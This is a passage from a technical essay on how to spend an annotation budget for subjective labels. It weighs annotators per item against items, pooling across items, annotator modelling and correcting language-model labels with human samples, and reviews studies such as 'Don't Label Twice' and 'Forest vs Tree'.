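Carelessness can also make weighting worse. Trap questions flagged people who claimed to be Hispanic 22 percentage points more often than White respondents, probably because many insincere respondents falsely claim to be Hispanic. If a pool has too few Hispanic annotators, weighting gives the false claimants' labels extra influence, so it makes sense to screen before weighting.

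Even successful screening can move an average further from the truth. Before screening, the Pew sample had Trump and Harris tied at 48%, close to the actual result. Removing people who failed the trap questions put Harris three points ahead, and screening with the automated service put her six points ahead. The remaining respondents leaned towards Harris, and the careless respondents' answers had offset that bias.

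## With a fixed budget, is it better to add annotators or items?

A project that can pay for 10,000 labels could buy one label for each of 10,000 comments or 20 labels for each of 500. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

### Estimating a dataset's average

Suppose the project draws a platform's comments at random to estimate how toxic people find them on average. Spreading the same number of labels over more items shrinks the item part of the three-part variance formula and leaves the other two parts unchanged. So if new items are free, one label per item gives the most precise average.

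Ignoring annotator effects, the same total number of labels gives a variance 1 + (K − 1)r times as large with K labels per item as with one, where r is the reliability of a single rating. This is the design effect from surveys, with items in place of interviewers. *Cluster Optimal Sample Size for Demographic and Health Surveys* (Aliaga and Ren, 2006) applies it to household surveys, where women from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

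Extra labels on the same item waste less of the budget when annotators disagree more. At five labels per item, 10,000 ratings of how safe places look in photographs (reliability 0.14) give about as much precision as 6,400 labels on separate items. For ratings of word-pair similarity (reliability 0.57), 10,000 labels give only about as much precision as 3,000 on separate items.

The calculation changes if items cost money. Let c_item be what a project pays once for each item, for example to write it, and let c_label be the price of one label. A budget C then buys N = C/(c_item + K c_label) items. Putting this N into the variance and finding the K that makes it smallest gives a textbook formula, which Aliaga and Ren take from a 1977 book by the statistician William Cochran:

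$$K_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{label}}} \times \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

If the result is below 1, a project should use one label per item, as the university lecture *Optimum Sample Sizes for Two-Stage Cluster Sampling* (2025) explains. For the four kinds of rating whose reliability appeared earlier, the best whole numbers are:

| What people rated | Item costs as much as 1 label | 10 labels | 100 labels |
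|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two words (r = 0.57) | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Creativity of drawings (r = 0.39) | 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Safety of AI responses about mental health (r = 0.27) | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Apparent safety of places in photographs (r = 0.14) | 3 | 8 | 25 |

A comment copied from a website costs almost nothing, so for such items even the first column favors larger panels more than it should. A long chatbot conversation that someone has to hold before it can be labeled could belong in the second or third column. The time annotators spend reading an item doesn't count as an item cost, because the project pays for it again with every label.

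Choosing a K slightly above or below the best value adds little to the cost. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a medical example in which each patient costs 60 and each measurement costs 10. The formula gives an optimum of 3.74 measurements per patient. A study of the required precision costs 8,400 with four measurements per patient, 8,640 with three and 9,000 with six, but 12,180 with only one.

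### Choosing the better of two classifiers

Many test sets are built to find out which of two models is better. Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this problem for yes/no classifiers in *Don't Label Twice*. They define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole annotator pool would choose, so their result applies to opinions if the target is the majority view. They assume that a randomly chosen annotator gives the correct label with a probability q above one half. The project takes the majority vote of K labels on each item and picks the classifier that agrees with more of these votes.

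An item helps show which of two classifiers is better only if they give different answers, in which case one gains a point and the other doesn't. If the better classifier's true accuracy is ε higher, its average lead per item on the test set is only (2q − 1)ε, because wrong labels sometimes give the point to the classifier that answered incorrectly. With q = 0.7, for example, a true lead of five percentage points appears as two on average.

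A majority vote of three makes the labels more accurate, so more of the true lead shows. The visible lead grows by this factor:

$$\frac{2M_3(q)-1}{2q-1} = 1 + 2q(1-q)$$

M₃(q) is the chance that a majority of three is correct. The factor by which the lead grows can't exceed 1.5, which it approaches as the labels approach coin flips. But three labels per item leave a third as many items, which makes the standard error of the average lead √3 (about 1.73) times as large. The lead would have to grow by the same factor to break even.

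Suppose a project has 3,000 labels, each correct 70% of the time, to compare two classifiers that make independent errors and have true accuracies of 75% and 80%. The better classifier scores higher about 97% of the time with one label per item, 93% with three and 91% with five.

Dorner and Hardt proved that one label per item is best for large enough budgets. For smaller budgets, they computed exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no meaningful exception. The advantage grows when a benchmark compares many models. In one of their examples, the best model is ten points more accurate than its rivals, and 1,500 single labels are enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that it outranks as many as 16 of them. By the same bound, three labels per item would give that guarantee against only two rivals.

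The calculation also assumes that every item is equally hard to label, which overstates the benefit of majority votes. Taking the majority of three labels barely improves accuracy on comments that divide people 51 to 49, and there is little room for improvement on comments that divide them 99 to 1.

Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions:

- A project may need a classifier's exact accuracy, not just a ranking. With independent errors, a classifier that is right 80% of the time would score only 62% on single labels that are right 70% of the time. It would score 70% on majority votes of five.
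- New items may be expensive.
- The label errors may favour the worse classifier, for example because its developers trained it on part of the test set and it learned the annotators' mistakes. More single labels would then make the wrong result more certain, while majority votes could correct it.
- Majority votes may improve the labels much more on the items that only the better classifier gets right.

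They also suggest that it might help to collect two labels per item and add a third only when those two disagree. This gives the same majority votes as three labels, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. It takes 2 + 2q(1 − q) labels per item on average, or at most 2.5. By the rough rule above, the visible lead would then have to grow by a factor of up to 1.58, which is more than the possible 1.5. One label per item therefore keeps a narrow advantage.

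The assumption that q is above one half can fail if the annotator pool differs from the target population. If 55% of the population but only 45% of the pool would call a comment toxic, each label is more likely to be wrong than right. Dorner and Hardt warn that benchmark results can then be misleading. They advise first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, and assigning items to annotators with relevant expertise where necessary.

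### One or two ratings per translation

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar recommendation, based on real ratings of machine translations. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three people rated every translation of 181 documents, which produced nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages.

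Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing from these ratings and compared them in pairs. They counted a pair as stable if every significant difference between two systems in the first study had the same direction in the second. Studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on each of n/2 documents.

Adding documents helps because two translators rank the systems more similarly when the rankings cover more documents. On a single document, their rankings had an average correlation of only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents that both had rated, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85.

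The researchers also tested ways of assigning the work that cost nothing extra. For German, giving one translator every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability compared with assigning the translations freely, because each translator's strictness largely cancels out when the systems are compared.

The annotators were trained experts who followed detailed guidelines, so the result may not apply to untrained people giving opinions. Riley and colleagues also point out that a stable ranking isn't necessarily the true one.

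### Comparing models with the spread of opinion

The recommendation can reverse when a project wants to know how well a model reproduces the range of people's answers. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, compared different splits of a budget by simulation. They fitted a statistical distribution to each of several real datasets and used it to generate items with realistic disagreement. For each item they then drew three sets of K answers:

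1. Human labels, drawn from the item's population split.
2. Answers from model A, drawn from the same split, so that A imitates people perfectly.
3. Answers from model B, drawn from a split that they had mixed with 10 to 40% random noise.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each budget and each K, with budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels and K from 1 to 500. They then calculated a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference between A and B at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant.

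Pandita and colleagues used five datasets from four sources. The Stanford toxicity dataset is Kumar and colleagues' collection of social media comments. The smaller DICES set has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 people. D3code has 4,554 items that 4,309 people from 21 countries labelled for offensiveness. The fourth source is a set of 2,000 tweets about jobs with five labels each. Pandita and colleagues used two of the questions about these tweets and counted them as separate datasets.

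They scored the models in four ways. Accuracy is how often a model's most common answer matches people's. Total variation adds up the gaps between the model's and people's shares for every possible answer. "Wins" counts the items on which A has the smaller total variation. KL divergence also compares the shares, and heavily penalises a model that almost never gives an answer many people give.

On every dataset, at least one of these metrics could tell the models apart with 1,000 labels or fewer. Pandita and colleagues report that these minimal budgets almost always had more than ten labels per item. The following results are for 30% noise, and show the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the best K at that budget:

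| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Items left for total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 1,000 labels, K = 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 1,000 labels, K = 140 | 7 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 labels, K = 1 | 250 labels, K = 40 | 6 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 labels, K = 100 | 250 labels, K = 240 | 1 |

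When the metric was accuracy, one or two labels per item were best on four of the five datasets, because K, the number of labels per item, is also the number of answers drawn from each model. If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, model A answers "toxic" 70% of the time, and model B might do so 64% of the time. A single answer from each reveals some of that difference. The most common of 100 answers is almost certainly "toxic" for both, which hides the difference. In a simulation based on the toxicity data, with 2,500 labels and 20% noise, A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with K = 1, but only 41% of the time with K = 100. Ties account for part of that fall.

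The results for total variation shouldn't be used to design a real test. A test set of eight comments works in the simulation because B has the same share of noise on every item. Real models can do well on insults and badly on sarcasm, and eight comments would probably miss such differences.

The best K also depended on how Pandita and colleagues measured reliability. They found the smallest p-values for total variation with 40 to 240 labels per item, but the narrowest confidence intervals with one to eight.

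### How much data numerical ratings need

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) used a similar simulation for numerical ratings, shifting model B's average rating for each item up or down at random by a limited amount. They fitted the simulation to seven datasets and concluded that even five to ten responses per item aren't enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to get a significant difference in mean absolute error, the average gap between a model's mean rating and people's.

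With mean absolute error, the budget required for the middle of three sizes of shift was 2,000 labels on the toxicity data, 20,000 on MultiDomain-Agreement and 100,000 on the Brexit tweets. The real Brexit dataset has only 6,720 labels. Halving the shift increased the first two figures fivefold, and 100,000 labels were no longer enough for the Brexit tweets.

For the middle shift, the best K was 100 on six of the seven datasets. That was the largest value in those results, so the true optimum could be higher. For "wins", the paper's conclusion recommends more items and fewer responses, but its tables show K = 100 as the best choice on the same six datasets.

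### Is it the target or the scoring rule?

The panel size needed to study the spread of opinion depends largely on the formula used to score the models, so the large panels these results seem to call for may not always be necessary.

Suppose 70% of people would call each comment in a test set toxic. One model predicts 70% every time. A worse model predicts 80% for half of the comments and 60% for the other half. If the score is the average absolute gap between the prediction and the panel's share, the results are:

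| Labels per item | Correct model | Worse model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

With one label per item, adding more items would never show which model is better. The worse model's errors in the two directions cancel, because the absolute difference between a prediction and a label of 0 or 1 changes linearly with the prediction. A project that uses this score therefore has to buy more labels per item. The exact tie at five labels comes from the round numbers in this example.

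With squared gaps, by contrast, the worse model's average is 0.01 larger whatever the panel size. With 1,000 labels, that difference has a standard error of about 0.0029, whether the project labels 1,000 comments once each or 50 comments 20 times each. If the models' errors vary from comment to comment, as they would in practice, labelling more comments is better. One label per item can therefore be the best choice even when the target is the full split of opinion.

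The same is true of KL divergence if each model outputs its probabilities directly, because the difference between two models' scores is then linear in the panel's shares. The simulation in *Forest vs Tree* instead estimated each model's probabilities from K sampled answers, which probably explains at least part of why KL divergence did best with 100 or more answers per item on four of the five datasets. Model answers are usually much cheaper than human labels, so a real project could collect 100 model answers and one human label per item.

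One label per item is enough to show which model is closer to people's opinions, but not how close it is, because subtracting the noise from the score requires at least two labels per item. Single labels also don't show which items people disagree on.

### When the same people label many items

Both simulations treat every label as coming from a different person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens without this assumption. It resamples real labels from three of the datasets, either drawing annotators separately for each item or keeping track of the same annotators across items.

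On DICES, with 5,000 labels and 30% noise in model B, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers drew annotators separately and 0.045 when they kept track of them. Both are below 0.05, but tracking annotators made a bigger difference when the models were more alike. With 20% noise, the difference in accuracy was significant with 25,000 labels if the draws were separate, but not even with 50,000 if the researchers tracked annotators. For F1, tracking annotators raised the number of labels needed from 5,000 to 50,000.

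The Stanford toxicity comments came in batches of 20, and the same people labelled every comment in a batch. When the resampling preserved the batches, the budget needed for a significant result rose from 500 labels to 2,500 for four of the eight metrics, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 for three others. The researchers tested only a few budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase for accuracy could be from twofold to tenfold.

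Higher p-values and budgets are what one would expect, since annotator effects don't shrink when the same people label more items.

Tracking annotators also raised the best K for mean absolute error, from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. Pandita and colleagues recommend that dataset makers consider more annotators per item. But in the DICES simulation, K is both the number of labels per item and the number of people in the whole study. A project could also add people without buying more labels per item, by having different annotators label different items, and the DICES results don't show which approach is better. In the toxicity data, where different batches had different annotators, one label per item remained the best choice for accuracy.

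### Where the studies still disagree

The differences in target, scoring rule and independence explain much of the disagreement, but not all of it. The clearest remaining conflict concerns accuracy. These are the smallest significant budgets and the best K at 30% noise:

| Dataset | *Forest vs Tree* | Real labels, annotators drawn separately | Real labels, annotators tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 1,000 labels, K = 1 | 5,000 labels, K = 40 | 5,000 labels, K = 40 |
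| D3code | 2,500 labels, K = 2 | 10,000 labels, K = 100 | not tested |
| Stanford toxicity | 2,500 labels, K = 1 | 500 labels, K = 1 | 2,500 labels, K = 1 |

Tracking annotators can't explain the jump from K = 1 to K = 40 on DICES, because the jump also appeared when the researchers drew annotators separately. The simulations also differ in that the earlier one generated new items from a fitted distribution, while the later one resampled real labels. The toxicity dataset has only five labels per comment, so a resampled panel of 20 repeats the same few people. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity, so the number of labels per item in the original data seems to matter. Neither paper explains why the best K for accuracy differs so much.

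Dorner and Hardt's theorem doesn't settle the question either, because their classifiers give one fixed answer per item, whereas a larger K in these simulations changes the models' answers as well as the human labels. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that their result depends on particular assumptions about comparisons with two possible answers. A fairer test of how to spend an annotation budget would hold the models' answers fixed and vary only the number of human labels.

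### Labels for training

The evidence is mixed for projects that use the labels to train a model. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, added controlled amounts of noise to the labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. As the noise increased, relabelling old examples became more important than adding new ones. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study that found the same for some simple models with very noisy labels, and a 2021 study that found the opposite for modern language models with realistic noise.

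The number of labels needed per item also depends on what the model should learn. In Kohli's experiments on ChaosNLI, about ten labels per item were nearly enough for predicting how people's answers were distributed, but learning to recognise which items people disagree on took 20 to 50. These experiments kept the number of items fixed, so they don't show whether it would have been better to spend the money for extra labels on new items.

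### Splitting the budget

A project can vary K across items. With 10,000 labels, it could collect 20 labels on each of 50 randomly chosen items and one label on each of 9,000 others. Even if it left those 50 items out of the dataset's average, the standard error would be only about 5% larger than with one label on each of 10,000 items.

In return, the 50 items would give a rough estimate of the reliability r, which the formula for the best K requires. If the project labeled these items first, it could still change its plan for the other 9,000 labels. It would also learn whether annotators understand the instructions and how often people are closely divided, which it couldn't learn from one label per item.

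## Can models make up for few labels per item by pooling across items?

One label for each of 10,000 comments gives very little information about any single comment. That may not matter if the labels are used to train a model, because a model learns from many comments at once. When a hundred comments contain much the same insult, the sampling errors of their panels can cancel in the model's predictions. This is the best argument for worrying less about small panels, and it is largely right for ordinary items.

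### Learning a split of opinion from single labels

Suppose a share p of people would call a comment toxic, and a model predicts the share m. Training usually minimises a penalty called log loss, which is −log m if an annotator's label is "toxic" and −log(1 − m) if it isn't. When the labels come from randomly chosen people, the average penalty is:

$$-p\log m-(1-p)\log(1-m)$$

This is smallest when m equals p. *Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2021) proves the same for any number of possible answers. Therefore, even a model trained on only one random person's label per item does best by predicting how the whole population would divide on each item.

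If 70% of people would call a comment toxic, the average of three labels on it has a standard error of 26 percentage points. If a dataset has 100 such comments, all using the same mild insult and each with three labels, a model that detects the similarity can in effect average all 300 labels, which reduces the standard error to 2.6 points.

The model has to be trained on individual labels, because majority votes overstate the larger share. If 70% of annotators would choose a label, a model trained on the majority votes of three-person panels would learn 78% instead, however many comments the training data included.

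### When similar items mislead

Real comments differ, so suppose the share of people who would call a comment toxic averages 70% across the 100 comments, with a standard deviation of ten points. Using that average for every comment gives a typical error of about ten points, far less than the 26 points from using each comment's own three labels.

The best estimate combines the comment's own average with the pooled estimate from similar comments. The weight on the comment's own average should equal the reliability of that average among the similar comments. With three labels, that weight is 13%, and the combined estimate is typically off by about nine points. With 100 labels per comment, the weight would be 83%, so pooling helps most when comments have the fewest labels.

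Now suppose one of the comments is a friendly joke that borrows the insult, and only 30% of people would call it toxic. The combined estimate for this comment is centred on 65%, whereas an estimate from its own three labels would be centred on 30%. Pooling greatly reduces the error for typical comments but increases it for unusual ones like this. If such jokes are rare, no average over the dataset will show the increase.

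Small groups pose a similar problem. Suppose 5% of annotators belong to a group that reads a certain phrase differently from everyone else, and each comment gets three labels. If 100 comments contain the phrase, about 15 of their 300 labels will come from the group, enough for a rough estimate of how it reads the phrase. If only three comments contain it, there is a 63% chance that none of the nine labels comes from the group, which would leave the model with no data on the group's reading.

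Pooling also assumes that different comments have different annotators. If the same three people supply all 300 labels, and stable differences between people make up 10% of the variance, the standard error is 8.7 points instead of 2.6.

### How close trained models come

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on ChaosNLI, where each item has 100 labels. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on about 943,000 examples from SNLI and MNLI that each had a single label. Then they compared its predictions with the 100 labels, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (lower is better):

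| Prediction | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary training | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Recalibrated on the majority labels of 100 items | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Recalibrated on 100 labels for each of 100 items | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Second panel of 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI items, a model trained on nearly a million examples came no closer to people's opinions than chance, although it picked the most popular answer 63% of the time. The proof describes an ideal model with unlimited data, but real networks tend to be overconfident. Some of the SNLI and MNLI labels had also been filtered by voting, so they weren't purely the answers of random individuals. ChaosNLI's items are also unusually divisive, which makes them a hard test.

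Recalibration corrects part of the model's overconfidence. It divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen to fit the predictions to a few densely labelled items. Using ten such items worked nearly as well as using 100. But because the number is the same for every item, it can't capture which items people disagree on. One MNLI item pairs the premise that a professor began her career as a judge's clerk with the statement that her career benefited from it. People split 33% for entailment, 66% for neutral and 1% for contradiction. The recalibrated model came close on entailment, at 31%, but gave contradiction 10%.

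A recent experiment confirms that the form of the labels matters. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with seven billion parameters on ChaosNLI. Rewarding it for the majority label raised its accuracy from 60% to 70% but increased the distance between its predictions and the distribution of people's answers from 0.375 to 0.477. Rewarding it for matching the full distribution, with extra weight on divisive items, reduced the distance to 0.181 and raised accuracy to 77%. However, the training items had 100 labels each, so the experiment shows what is lost by training on majority labels but not how well a model can do with three labels per item.

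### Sharing labels between items with similar votes

Another approach pools labels across items before training. Label distribution learning trains a model to predict the whole distribution of answers to an item. Its population-level version treats an item's labels as a small sample from a population and enlarges that sample with labels from other items.

Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, compare two ways of choosing which items to pool. Clustering sorts all items into a limited number of groups with similar label distributions and gives every item its group's distribution. Neighbourhood pooling combines each item's labels with those of every item whose label distribution is within a set KL divergence of its own. Both methods assume that the population interprets items with similar labels in much the same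 way.

When votes decide which items count as similar, the groups reflect the sampling error that pooling is supposed to remove. Suppose 70% of people would call half of a dataset's comments toxic and 90% would call the other half toxic. If a project with five labels per comment pools all the comments with unanimous "toxic" votes, the pooled share is 100%, but the true average for those comments is 86%. Pooling identical votes adds no information, however many comments are pooled. Including comments with less similar votes avoids this but mixes the two kinds of comment. Some clustering methods do better in principle, because they model the votes as random draws and can place a unanimous comment in a group with a 90% share. With one label per item, there are no vote patterns to compare.

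The reported gains are hard to interpret because Weerasooriya and colleagues scored the predictions against the pooled labels. For one question about 2,000 job-related tweets, the KL divergence between a model's predictions and the labels fell from 1.09 with the raw labels to between 0.27 and 0.37 with clustering, and to 0.03 or less with neighbourhood pooling. But a typical tweet's neighbourhood included at least 875 of the 1,000 training tweets, so most tweets had nearly the same label distribution after pooling, and a model can predict that distribution without using the tweet's text.

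Better agreement with pooled labels doesn't show that a model agrees better with people. On a set of photographs of facial expressions, each circle contained every training image. The model then named the most common pooled emotion correctly 100% of the time, but its KL divergence rose from 0.08 to more than 1.

### Modelling each annotator

A model can learn how each annotator labels and predict how that person would have labeled items they never saw, much as a film service predicts a subscriber's ratings. Pooling by votes ignores who gave them.

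*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses such predictions to simulate juries. The user chooses the jury's composition, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system picks annotators from the dataset who fit the description, predicts how each would rate a new comment and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

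The annotator model's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same answer for everyone. It also predicted the dataset's aggregated labels better, with an average error of 0.27 points instead of 0.41. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries, they gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows how much the classifications depend on whose opinions count, but not whether the new ones match what real juries would decide.

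The method needs labels that identify the annotator, and enough labels per person to learn from. Since demographic categories alone predict individual labels poorly, most of the information has to come from each person's own answers. If a dataset has 20 annotators from a group, 1,000 simulated juries still draw on the views of only those 20 people. If 80% of the group would call a comment toxic, an estimate of that share from even perfect models of the 20 would have a standard error of nine points.

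Representing more people means recruiting more annotators, which is cheaper if each one labels only a few items. *Cost-Efficient Subjective Task Annotation and Modeling through Few-Shot Annotator Adaptation* (Golazizian, Omrani and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method for doing this. First, a small group labels the whole dataset, and a model trained on their labels learns what annotators have in common. Each new annotator then labels between 16 and 128 items, and the researchers adjust a copy of the model to that person. The method assumes that the first group shares most of its judgements with later recruits.

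Golazizian and colleagues tested it on 2,000 Reddit posts that 24 people had labelled as moral or non-moral. With six people in the first stage and 128 labels from each of the other 18, the average F1 score across all 24 was 0.798, compared with 0.776 for a model trained on everyone's labels for all the training posts. On the Brexit tweets, the average was 0.439 with three full annotators and 128 labels from each of the other three, compared with 0.431 for training on all the labels.

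The savings are slightly smaller than claimed. Golazizian and colleagues say the Reddit result used 25% of the budget, but they leave out the second stage, which brings the total to about 30%. They also report a 6.7-point gain on the Brexit tweets with half the budget, but this depended on giving each new annotator equal numbers of tweets they would and wouldn't call hateful, which is impossible without knowing the labels in advance. With randomly chosen tweets, the score for new annotators was 0.433, practically the same as with full training.

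### Correcting a model's labels with a few human ones

Large language models can label a whole dataset for very little money, but their labels may be biased. If a project only needs an average, it can measure the bias on a random sample of items and subtract it. With model labels Ĥ for all N items and human labels H for n of them, the estimate is:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat H_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(H_i-\hat H_i)$$

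Suppose a model labels 50% of 10,000 comments toxic. On a random sample of 500 of them, it labels 51% toxic and people label 42% toxic. The model's rate on the sample is nine points too high, so subtracting nine points from 50% gives a corrected estimate of 41%. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the model is, because the model's errors affect both the 50% and the nine-point gap, and the subtraction cancels them.

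A better model makes the estimate more precise, but for opinions the gain is limited. If the model in this example gives the same label as the human annotator 80% of the time, the standard error falls from 2.2 points to 2.0, so 500 human labels give the same precision as about 630 without the model. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average opinion about every item couldn't predict which annotator would label it. If r is the reliability of a single rating, such a model makes each human label worth at most 1/(1 − r) labels. That limit is about 2.3 for ratings of how similar two words are and only 1.16 for ratings of how safe places look in photographs.

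Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, extend the correction to separate averages for different groups of people. Their method, Perspective-Driven Inference, sends more of the human work to groups whose labels the model predicts badly:

1. Collect 100 human labels at random.
2. Train a second model to predict, from an annotator's demographics, how large the language model's squared error will be.
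3. Collect another 100 labels in three batches, favouring annotators for whom the predicted error is large, and update the error predictions after each batch.
4. Weight every human label by the inverse of its chance of being collected.

The last step, inverse-probability weighting, corrects for the uneven sampling. A label that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten labels, and one that had a 50% chance counts as two. This only works if every label has some chance of selection, so the method always mixes in a little random sampling.

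Mehrotra and colleagues tested it on 1,000 ratings of politeness and 1,000 of offensiveness from POPQUORN, the dataset whose annotators matched the US population. The language model was GPT-5.2, with a few labelled examples in its prompt for the first column below. The table shows the average error in percentage points:

| Ratings | GPT-5.2 alone | Corrected, random sampling | Corrected, targeted sampling |
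|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness, people aged 50 and over | 16.3 | 13.6 | 11.2 |
| Politeness, mean of three age groups | 7.5 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| Offensiveness, people aged 50 and over | 24.5 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Offensiveness, mean of three age groups | 14.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Correction clearly helped with offensiveness. Targeting improved the estimates for the oldest group, which the model predicted worst, but worsened the average across groups. Mehrotra and colleagues present this trade-off as the purpose of the method. They found the same pattern with sarcasm ratings, where targeting lowered the error for Black annotators from 8.7 to 8.2 points but raised the average error from 8.6 to 9.5.

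The evidence for targeting is weak, though. On politeness, it gave the oldest group 12 labels instead of nine. Plain averages of nine and 12 yes/no labels would typically be off by about 13 and 11 points, so the three additional labels could explain the whole improvement. The 95% confidence intervals for this group contained the reference value in 95% of trials with targeting and 85% without, but that is a difference of only two trials out of 20. The reference value was the average of the group's ratings in the dataset, probably fewer than 50 of them for politeness, so the result is little evidence about older Americans in general.

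Targeting can't help where the model is equally wrong about all groups. Mehrotra and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in the model's errors on an irony dataset or on the Brexit tweets, and didn't run the method on either. They advise checking for such differences in the first random batch. Asking the language model to answer as a member of a given group was no substitute for human labels. On offensiveness, the confidence intervals from these role-played answers contained the reference value only 13% of the time.

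### What one label per comparison can identify

Developers of chatbots often have one person compare each pair of answers. A model trained on enough of these comparisons can learn what share of people would prefer each answer, by the same argument as for single toxicity labels. It can't learn why people disagree, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove. Consider three populations that choose between answers A and B:

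| Population | Chooses A | Changes its answer when asked again | Would decline to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between A and B | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half firmly prefer A, half firmly prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds A and B equally good and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

A developer would want to treat these populations differently. In the first, there is no stable preference for a chatbot to adapt to, while in the second, a chatbot that adapts to each user could satisfy everyone. But anonymous single choices look the same in all three populations, so collecting more of them doesn't help distinguish the populations. Saravanan and colleagues cite a related 2025 result by Chidambaram and colleagues, that choices between two answers generally don't reveal hidden differences between people unless annotators also give richer feedback.

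Two changes to the data separate the three cases. Letting annotators decline to choose shows how many have no preference. Asking the same people the same question again shows how much of the disagreement is persistent. Score a choice of A as 1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance across people of each person's average score. Then:

$$P(\text{two people differ})-P(\text{one person differs from their earlier answer})=\frac{\tau}{2}$$

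In the table, τ is 1 for the firmly divided population and 0 for the other two. For Abercrombie and colleagues' repeated labels of offensive language, τ is about 0.12, which matches the 19% of the variance found earlier. The formula assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If they remember and repeat their first answer, the disagreement looks more persistent than it is.

A project can afford enough repeats to estimate how often people contradict themselves across a whole dataset. A thousand repeats, spread over many comparisons, would give a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Estimating τ separately for each comparison would take far more repeats. Saravanan and colleagues tested their theory only on synthetic data, which satisfies its assumptions by construction.

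Many different comparisons by the same person can also reveal stable preferences, if the comparisons share a feature such as answer length. Suppose people choose the shorter of two answers 60% of the time overall. If each person has a 60% chance of choosing the shorter answer in every comparison, about 90% of people will choose it between four and eight times in ten. If 60% of people always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, everyone will choose the shorter answer either ten times or never. To tell these cases apart, the data must record who made each choice, and the analyst has to guess that length is what matters.

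Community Alignment, the large preference dataset described earlier, supports this kind of analysis because each annotator completed many conversations. It also has 2,582 sets of answers that at least ten people judged. With ten people, the standard error for an even split is still 16 percentage points, but ten labels can show that a population is divided, which a single label can't. Measuring how consistently a person answers would still require asking them the same question twice.

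Zhang and colleagues designed the dataset to address a different problem, which adding annotators can't solve because people can only express preferences between the answers they see. Some people would want a chatbot to offer religious comfort to a user who is struggling with a loss, and others would want it to offer secular advice. If all the candidate answers are secular, the labels won't reflect this disagreement.

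Sets of answers written by language models often leave out some values. When Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models write sets of four answers to everyday requests, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values. Telling a model to write four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Another language model labeled the values, and its labels matched human labels 80 to 91% of the time. Standard training methods captured preferences for traditional answers much better with these more diverse sets than with PRISM, whose answers came from 21 different models.

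### Why pooled estimates need densely labelled test items

The same few labels per item can't validate a pooled estimate, because even a perfect estimate would differ from them. Comparing averages isn't enough either. Suppose a model predicts that 70% of people would call each of 1,000 comments toxic, while the true figure is 50% for half of them and 90% for the rest. With one label per comment, about 70% of the labels would be "toxic", so the model would look well calibrated even though it is off by 20 percentage points on every comment.

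Collecting labels from two different people for each item can reveal the problem. If the model predicts m and the labels are y₁ and y₂, counted as 1 or 0, then (m − y₁)(m − y₂) averages (m − p)², the true squared error, because the two people's deviations from p are independent. For the 1,000 comments, this average would be about 0.04, with a standard error of 0.007. Its square root gives a typical error of about 20 points.

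But two labels per comment are too few to show which comments the model gets wrong. If 100 people label a comment and split evenly, the standard error is five percentage points, so a prediction of 70% is clearly wrong for that comment. This matters most for unusual items, where pooling is least trustworthy and a tester has few similar items to average over. Checking the prediction for such an item requires more labels on the item itself.

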